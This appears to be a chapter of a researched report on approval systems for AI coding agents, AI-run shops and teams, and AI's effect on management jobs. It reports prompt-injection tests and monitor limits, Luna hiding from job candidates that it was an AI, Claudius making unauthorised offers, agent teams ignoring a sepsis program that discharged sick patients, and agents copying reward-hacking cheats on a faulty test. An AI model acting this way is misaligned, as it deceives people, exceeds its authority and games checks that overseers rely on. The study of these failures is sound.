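Many users had moved their approvals to level 3 before that, without any AI check. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to operate a computer. For these users, auto mode added supervision. Anthropic's engineers conceded in March that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt with care. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems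 themselves.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the network. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and a separate AI agent reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

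Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. But neither a person nor an AI had to judge the 93% of actions that stayed inside the sandbox, so a firm can avoid most approval decisions by limiting what an agent can reach.

The two systems differ in what they check and what information they use. The details of Codex's reviewer come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its documentation.

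| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the AI check | Most commands, network use and edits outside the project | Actions that would leave the sandbox |
| What the check receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions, without its explanations or most results | The user's messages, the agent's actions and visible updates, and relevant results |
| When repeated blocks stop it | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn of work |

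On test cases that OpenAI constructed, Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 83% in Anthropic's March test, because the cases were different. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantees and isn't designed to catch a model that strategically hides its intent.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tested whether hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads could make it act against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference is limited evidence about the approval systems, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval check at all, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves.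 For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate without a check was 19.03%, so Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To find out how well people do the same job, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment with an agent that asked for permission as usual. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

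Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if repetition wears down attention. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also counted the disagreements, which makes it possible to work out what a person would add to the classifier.

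| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would stop 943 commands (937 + 6) and miss the other 110. This would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6% of them, or about 16. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the classifier in place. Someone who saw three prompts a day instead of a hundred might read them more carefully, or might assume that the classifier had already dealt with anything serious.

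### What the 13.6% can support

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made it the default. The comparison used only "clearly dangerous" commands, which probably suits a classifier with a long list of things to block. It also didn't measure how many harmless commands either side would have stopped. An unusable classifier that blocked 89% of all commands would have scored just as well, though the March test makes it unlikely that this one blocks so many.

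The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and no real project was at risk, but developers on real projects admit to similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so real users may catch more of the worst commands than the testers did.

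Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of seven types of action. The sample wasn't representative, but it gives no reason to think that high stakes alone make people read approval prompts.

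The rarity of threats probably matters more. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Many did so partly by refusing harmless commands as well, and only about one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

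Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. People who reviewed every action themselves approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Another group had an automated reviewer, but prompts for the overreaching actions still reached a person, and people approved 46.1% of them. An automated check may therefore achieve little if it refers doubtful actions back to the user. Claude Code's classifier sends most of its refusals to the agent instead of the user.

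In the three tests, people stopped 14%, 60% and 66% of bad actions. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, and in that respect Anthropic's study is the most realistic. It is good evidence that people who click through long runs of mostly harmless prompts provide little protection, but it doesn't show that someone who expects trouble and sees few requests would do as badly.

The classifier's score also varies with the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) independently tested the March version on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about how far the agent could go. The system let through 81% of the unsafe actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's results. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't treat the two results as contradictory. However, vague requests are fairly common in real work, and they are the ones that most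 need approval.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the projects it protects. In tests with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic arranged these tests, as it did the Trajectory Labs comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a response to the announcement of the same name, Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed and asks for more independent confirmation.

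### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model scored each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

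These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose the systems flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions and 381 manual ones, and 24 in each group did serious harm. The rates would be 24/1,000 = 2.4% and 24/381 = 6.3%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode.

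Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them to run auto mode in isolated environments and not to rely on it for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their riskiest work under manual approval, which would raise the rate of serious harm under manual approval even if both modes worked equally well. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with testers.

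### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic. A plan describes the changes the agent would make, and the user can accept it or return it with corrections before the agent edits anything.

Approving an agent's plan and approving its commands require different knowledge. Most developers can tell whether a plan matches what they wanted, but to judge a command, they have to predict its effect on a computer, sometimes from a single cryptic line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that plans and displays of file changes give users the most information and the single-line commands in most approval prompts give the least.

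Developers also seem to intervene mostly over problems a plan would reveal. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, 54% when it picks a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% when it changes more than they asked for. Only 34% said they step in because the agent is about to run a risky or destructive command.

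Users may reject plans more often than commands because plans need more correction, and rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for a revision. The 39% rejection rate for plans also comes from ordinary use, so it doesn't measure how often users would notice a dangerous step buried in a long plan. It does suggest that people still exercise judgment when they're asked a question they can answer.

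Claude Code already combines the two kinds of approval. When a user accepts a plan, the first option on the standard menu starts the work in auto mode, so the user approves the plan and the classifier reviews the riskier actions that follow.

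## Putting an AI in charge of a business or a team

A developer who approves an agent's plan still decides what the agent works on. Some companies and researchers have gone further and given an AI the manager's job, including setting targets, hiring staff and deciding what to do about an employee who keeps turning up late. These trials test whether an AI can notice problems that nobody has pointed out, which a manager has to do but scheduling software and approval classifiers don't.

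### An AI chief executive for an office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), better tools and a manager.

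Claudius's boss was a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, Cash wrote that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval and that no price could leave a margin under 50%. People kept control of spending, because Claudius could not pay suppliers and had to check with a human before each purchase.

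After Cash arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. It denied more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 20% discount on a $30 T-shirt costs the shop $6, while a refund costs it $30, so one extra refund cancels the saving from five avoided discounts. Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite its CEO. The sales figures can't be used to check this, because Anthropic kept changing other parts of the setup.

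A procedure for handling requests for new products helped more than the CEO did. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering the customer. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident.

The procedure probably worked better because it gave Claudius new information, while Cash mostly gave it a second opinion from the same model. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another new agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, was more successful.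 Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one candidate. Claudius then announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected CEO, and the organizers had to put Cash back in charge. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, though it had no authority to make the offer and the pay was below California's minimum wage. Anthropic attributes many of these mistakes to the models' training to be helpful, which it says led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

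### A shop with human employees

Andon Labs then put an AI in charge of human staff. The company opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, on April 1, 2026, according to Pirate Wires. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and branding.

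Luna also does part of the shop work. According to Moneywise, customers tell Luna what they are buying over an old-fashioned telephone, and Luna totals it on a tablet. The employees receive packages and stock the shelves.

Luna's own post, *On Running a Real Business*, responds to a request for logs that would distinguish human decisions from AI ones. Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them without human input, and raises broken tools and strategic uncertainties with "the Board". Logs would be better evidence, since this is a manager's account of its own independence.

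Luna posted the job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire, whereas in the Philippine hiring experiment people made the hiring decisions after the AI's interviews. Luna filled the posts, but daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. A human manager would be unlikely to have this to hide, so a company that has people check its job interviews might not think to look for it.

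The day after the grand opening, Luna botched the staffing schedule and had to email employees to ask if anyone could come in, according to Claw Times, which relays reports by NBC News and Business Insider. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions scheduling problems and large, unnecessary orders. An AI manager could avoid some of these errors by using ordinary scheduling software.

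Luna could also see still images from a security camera. After noticing an employee on the phone during a slow hour, it rewrote the employee handbook with stricter phone rules. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said this felt "dystopian".

The shop's staff report to Luna, the AI, but their legal employer is Andon Labs, the company that put Luna in charge. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. If the shop fails, Andon Labs still owes them their wages.

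### The dismissal

Under Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.

Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, Stan reports, but for months it took no action under the employment contract. The handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026). A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to look up older documents. Luna hadn't looked up the handbook.

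Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended firing the employee, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

People started and finished this process, although headlines presented it as an AI firing a human. They asked whether the employee was still a good fit, which may have suggested the answer, since employers seldom ask that when they expect to hear yes. The episode is better evidence about monitoring than about dismissal. The agent could interview applicants but lost track of the rule, while a simple program connected to a time clock could have counted to three and drafted the first warning on time.

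The ratings below apply the scale of who decides to the shop.

| Task at Andon Market | Level | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and stocking goods | 0 | Employees do it |
| Taking customers' orders | 3 | Luna does it by phone and tablet |
| Hiring | 3 | Luna filled the posts but withheld that it was an AI |
| Scheduling | 3 | A staffing gap the day after opening |
| Monitoring | 3 | Luna formally recorded 6 of 17 late arrivals |
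| Dismissing | 2 | People prompted Luna, reviewed its advice and acted on it |
| Answering for the result | 0 | Andon Labs employs the staff |

By the paired test, most of the supervision here is more automated than the physical work, contrary to the bottom-up assumption. But the test measures who makes the decisions, not how good they are, and Andon Labs gave Luna this much authority as an experiment. An owner who relied on the shop for income would probably have taken back control of the staff rota after the first week.

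The business has done badly. Shortly after opening, Luna said it could turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By mid-August the shop had lost nearly $40,000, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article in TIME. One employee told TIME that the arrangement was sickening but they needed the job. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to an SFGATE reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was still losing money. A podcast team visited the shop and interviewed its employees for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on December 2, 2026. A photograph with the episode shows a tablet that lists Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest available.

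Some of the losses may have little to do with management, since plenty of boutiques run by people also fail. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows management errors more clearly. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the café's AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The employees were checking their manager's work. When they said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

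### Comparing AI managers with people and with each other

Neither of Andon Labs' shops had a matching human-run shop to compare it with. An older, smaller trial did compare AI and human managers, but only on a small part of the job. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes the trial, which took place at Student Marketing Agency, a Canadian firm whose student employees work remotely and choose their own hours. An AI manager from the company Inspira helped them plan their work, checked their timekeeping and sent reminders. Inspira and academics from three American universities divided 27 people into three groups, one with an AI manager, one with a human manager and one with both.

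| Manager | Planned the workday in advance | Logged in on time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 44% | 42% |
| Human | 45% | 44% |
| Both | 72% | 46% |

On these figures, the AI was about as good as a person at getting people to plan, and the two together were much better. Punctuality barely differed between the groups. The combination may have improved planning because software reminders and conversations with a person work in different ways, or simply because employees in the third group received more reminders. With about nine people in each group, two or three unusually organized members could also account for much of the difference.

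HR Daily Advisor describes what appears to be the same study, also with 27 employees of a digital marketing firm, but gives planning rates of 74.32% for the AI and 60.41% for the human manager. By these figures the AI clearly beat the human manager, whereas in the other account it only matched them. The trial is reasonable evidence that an AI can give a manager's routine reminders, but not enough to rank the two precisely.

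Planning and coordinating a whole project is harder. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which an AI manager splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to AI and simulated human workers, checks progress and changes the plan. The paper tests OpenAI's GPT-5 on 20 projects, such as launching an airline, running a marketing campaign and negotiating a contract, with five runs of each. In one version, GPT-5 reasoned about what to do at every step. In another, it assigned every task at the start, then left the workers alone. In the baseline, the kind of action it had to take was chosen at random.

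| How GPT-5 managed | Goals completed (out of 1) | Rules and limits respected (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The manager that stopped managing after the first step completed more of the goals than the one that managed step by step. Managing step by step also took far longer, averaging 46.9 hours per project, because tasks waiting on human workers delayed everything after them. It did improve compliance, most clearly in projects with many documents and audits. A company might accept the delay when preparing for a university accreditation, but probably not when launching a marketing campaign.

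Masters and colleagues ended each run after 100 management actions. This limit may have hurt the step-by-step manager more than the one that only handed out tasks, because the step-by-step manager could use up its actions on messages and inspections. The workers were also simulated, so frequent requests for updates could not annoy them. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and even in these tests it split projects into smaller tasks 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what an AI manager can do in late 2026. More recent research has instead examined whether teams of AI agents behave as safely as a single agent.

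### When every agent does only its own part

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, in which one project manager divided the work among eight coders. One job was to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

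Nobody can meet both goals. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost is

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving patients, and the teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for the two weaker models.

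The cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each wait for somebody else to call an ambulance. Each coder in a team had one piece of the program. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was sending sick patients home. When they did discover it, they more often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's problem. Differences in testing the program and in discovering and fixing the problem accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

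Most of the obvious remedies failed to close the gap reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review each other's work, having dedicated reviewers or the project manager approve it, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems. They told every coder to take responsibility for the whole system. They also told coders to report safety concerns to the project manager, but that can't help much if nobody has run the program and found a problem. A group chat helped some of the more capable models.

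Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, worked better. On average across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points compared with an ordinary team. A safety specification, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, and it didn't make them test more. Each measure had uneven results when used alone, and the combination was the most reliable.

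The AI safety lead had nothing to lose, so it would fail the *Oakwood* test for directing others "responsibly". But telling it that the whole result was its job still changed what it checked. A company can apparently get some of the benefits of responsibility by clearly assigning that responsibility to an AI, though the company remains accountable to the patients.

The results varied by task. On a second task, a program that recommends news articles, the gap between team and single agent was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on this task. Srinivasan and colleagues also assume that the single agent made the right choice, although its sepsis program would have cost the hospital more. That is easy to accept when a missed case means a death, but other trade-offs between safety and cost are less clear.

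### When one agent cheats

Teams can also spread bad behavior that a single agent rarely shows. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents and six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could be honest and either submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

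When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' code, with each piece labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Many of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which is unrelated to the shop's manager of the same name.

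Adding a reviewer that rejects cheats may not stop other agents from copying them. Vaid tried an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated themselves. That figure may not reflect copying, because in an earlier experiment 33% of agents on teams cheated in the first round, before seeing anybody's work, when told that code passing the tests would be accepted. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, and most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

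A rejected cheat can spread because the record still shows how to do it. Correct code failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only method shown that worked. Labeling a cheat as accepted adds something like permission, and agents often gave that acceptance as their reason for copying it.

Warnings from honest teammates helped more if they came before anyone approved the cheat. A message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But when the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An AI manager that approves too readily, as Seymour Cash did with refunds, could therefore do harm in a team of agents beyond the direct effect of each approval.

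Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors, one planted cheater was enough to start it. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. The cheating didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem in the networks followed the rule.

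Unusually, every task contained a fault that made honest success impossible, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

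### Old failures and current ones

Some of the failures in these trials came from older models. Anthropic wrote better instructions, which reduced Claudius's unwise discounts and its all-night conversations with Cash about "eternal transcendence." Newer models also plan better than GPT-5 did. A company that rejected AI managers because of those results alone would be relying on outdated evidence.

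The problems in teams are more likely to persist. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, a more capable model didn't reliably make a team safer, and a good result on one task didn't predict a good result on another. The newest model they tested, Mythos Preview, has since had successors. Vaid's results with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the right model can prevent at least one kind of spread, but a company would have to test a model in a team to find out whether it does.

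AI did a passable job when something prompted it, such as a job application, a customer's request for a product or a reminder that was due, but people had to step in when nothing prompted it. For example, nobody asked Claudius about the law on onions, and no message told Luna to reread its handbook. Better planning alone may not change this pattern. According to TechFeed's summary, Andon Labs similarly sees current agents as good at following direct instructions but weak at retaining knowledge over long periods and acting on their own initiative.

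People also kept the final say over dismissals, and so far they have mainly had to push a lenient AI manager to act. Petersson told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to pursue their goals. If so, the people reviewing an AI's dismissals could instead have to stop hasty ones.

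## Whether managers or the people they manage lose jobs first

Andon Market was a new shop, so no human manager lost a job when an AI took charge. Some established companies have cut thousands of office jobs while promising fewer layers of management. Other employers have cut back on hiring beginners. AI's abilities explain only part of either change, since firms also cut jobs after hiring too many people or when borrowing gets expensive.

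### Block's plan to do without middle managers

The most explicit attempt to replace managers with AI is at Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App. On February 26, 2026, Block announced that it was laying off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. Chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote in a letter to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (quoted in Kurtenbach, 2026).

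About five weeks later, Dorsey and Botha explained in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* what would replace the managers. They argued that management layers exist mainly to carry information. In the Roman army, eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten such groups formed a century under a centurion, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. The army needed these layers because one person can effectively manage only three to eight others, but each layer slowed the information.

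Block's employees work remotely, so there are written records of their plans, decisions, code and problems. Dorsey and Botha want an AI system to read those records and keep an up-to-date picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where the company's resources are going. They call this picture a "company world model". An engineer could then use the system to check another team's progress instead of waiting for two managers to talk.

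A similar model of Block's customers, based on their payments, would help decide what to offer them. In one example, the system detects that a restaurant's cash is running low before a slow season and puts together a short-term loan that no product manager decided to create.

Three kinds of job would remain. Individual contributors build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" each own a problem, such as why one group of merchants is leaving, and can draw people from other teams to solve it, perhaps for 90 days. "Player-coaches" still write code or design products and also help the people around them develop. Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent layer of middle managers.

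Under Block's plan, software takes over much of the monitoring and some of the task assignment. Player-coaches look after people, directly responsible individuals handle priorities, and humans still make ethical and high-stakes decisions. Block could therefore eliminate the middle manager job while its staff still did much of the supervising alongside other work.

Both authors have an interest in the plan looking good. Botha is a partner at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in Block, and Block's lead independent director, according to Payments Dive. But both authors admit that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the new structure will probably break before they work.

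### How many of the 4,000 could have been managers

The figure of 4,000 covers all ranks, but simple arithmetic limits how many of them could have been managers. Everyone in a company except the chief executive has a boss. If N people work there and each manager has s direct reports, then

number of managers = (N − 1) / s.

The table applies this to a company of 10,000 people that cuts 4,000 jobs. The last column shows the fewest non-managers who could lose their jobs, which happens if the company dismisses every manager.

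| Direct reports per manager | Managers in the company | Fewest non-managers among the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 3,330 | about 670 |
| 5 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| 8 | about 1,250 | about 2,750 |

No company dismisses all its managers, so the real number of non-managers who lost their jobs must be higher. Unless Block's managers had very small teams, most of the people it dismissed were not managers, even though Block has set out to remove management more openly than any other company. The share of managers who lost their jobs may still have been larger than the share of non-managers who did.

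How Block's leaders chose the number also suggests they weren't aiming only at managers. Dorsey said on a podcast that they worked out the fewest people needed to keep the service running, then to satisfy regulators, and then to keep their growth promises and rebuild the company around AI (Fortune, 2026).

### What Block has reported since

Block's *Form 8-K* (May 2026) reports that in the first half of April, AI tools, including one called Builderbot, checked more than 90% of the proposed changes to the company's live code. Builderbot was making 15% of the changes almost by itself, with people only deciding whether to release them. The 15% leaves out code that engineers wrote with AI's help, so the real gap between AI's share of the checking and its share of the writing is smaller.

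The filing also reports that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many code changes as in January. Some of that increase may come from the layoffs. If 100 engineers make 1,000 changes in a month, and later 60 engineers make the same 1,000, the number per engineer rises from 10 to about 17. If Block cut its engineers by 40%, like the rest of its staff, its total number of changes still rose by about 50%. The rate of incidents after a change was more than 70% lower than a year before, which Block credits to AI and to wider work on reliability.

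On the second-quarter earnings call of Block (2026), an analyst asked about progress. Dorsey answered that the company was "definitely on track" and cited the speed of its product releases as the main proof. Releases could be fast because information now reaches people without managers, or because engineers have better coding tools.

Block's profits don't settle the question either. Third-quarter gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) rose 22% from a year earlier to about $3.2 billion. Operating profit, excluding some unusual costs, rose 92% to $923 million. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes that increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also credits Cash App, along with steady consumer spending.

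The smaller payroll probably also raised profits. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or at least $200 million a quarter, and its adjusted operating profit rose by about $440 million. But it spent only 11% less on product development than a year earlier, according to *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a report by Taiwan's 商傳媒. Either most of the cuts fell outside product development, or Block spent some of the savings on other things, perhaps including AI. More lending and a smaller payroll both raise profits whether or not software coordinates the remaining staff.

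On November 4 Block began cutting jobs again, although Dorsey had argued in February that one large cut was better than repeated ones. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which summarizes a Business Insider report, says an internal message named customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations, and mentioned changes to reporting lines and "using better tools to handle routine tasks". Cutting routine work fits the assumption that automation moves from the bottom up better than it fits a plan to remove managers.

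### The fall in openings for managers

American job postings for middle managers were 42% lower in October 2024 than in April 2022, although hiring for other positions had recovered. The figure comes from Revelio Labs, which analyzes job postings and online career profiles, and is cited in Slashdot's *Middle Manager Hiring Has Plunged*, a summary of a Business Insider article. The same summary cites Live Data Technologies, which tracks employment records and found that middle managers made up 32% of layoffs in 2023, up from 20% in 2019.

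Quartz later reported the same 42% figure for late 2025. That figure was already circulating in December 2024, so Quartz's number is probably not a new measurement.

In the post *The 42% That Never Recovered*, Bara argues that AI is eliminating coordination jobs faster than physical ones. The post reports that among 8,500 small and medium-sized firms that use the payroll company Gusto, the average manager had three direct reports in 2019 and six in 2025. Microsoft's security teams went from 5.5 to 10 direct reports per manager. At the extreme, Meta's AI team has 50 employees per manager, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026).

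These examples can't be typical of the whole economy. If every manager's team doubled and the number of workers stayed the same, half the managers would lose their jobs. Live Data Technologies found that managerial positions fell by only 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025, Bara reports. Larger teams also don't, by themselves, show that AI has taken over any supervision.

UPS, the parcel company, is a rare case where figures exist for both managers and the people they manage. By October 2025 it had cut 14,000 management jobs and 34,000 operational ones, such as drivers and package sorters. More than twice as many operational workers as managers lost their jobs. But UPS had started with about 78,000 managers, who were about 18% of the two groups together, which implies roughly 355,000 operational workers. The rates were therefore

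- managers: 14,000 / 78,000 = 18%
- operational workers: 34,000 / 355,000 = about 10%.

A UPS manager was nearly twice as likely to lose their job as somebody in operations. Bara sees this as a sign that software can now coordinate parcels while robots still can't deliver them, and the earlier warehouse and delivery examples suggest the same. But UPS was also delivering less for Amazon and closing 93 buildings. The closures may help explain the difference, because a depot's manager is no longer needed once it closes, while its drivers can work from another one.

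### Gartner's forecast for 2026

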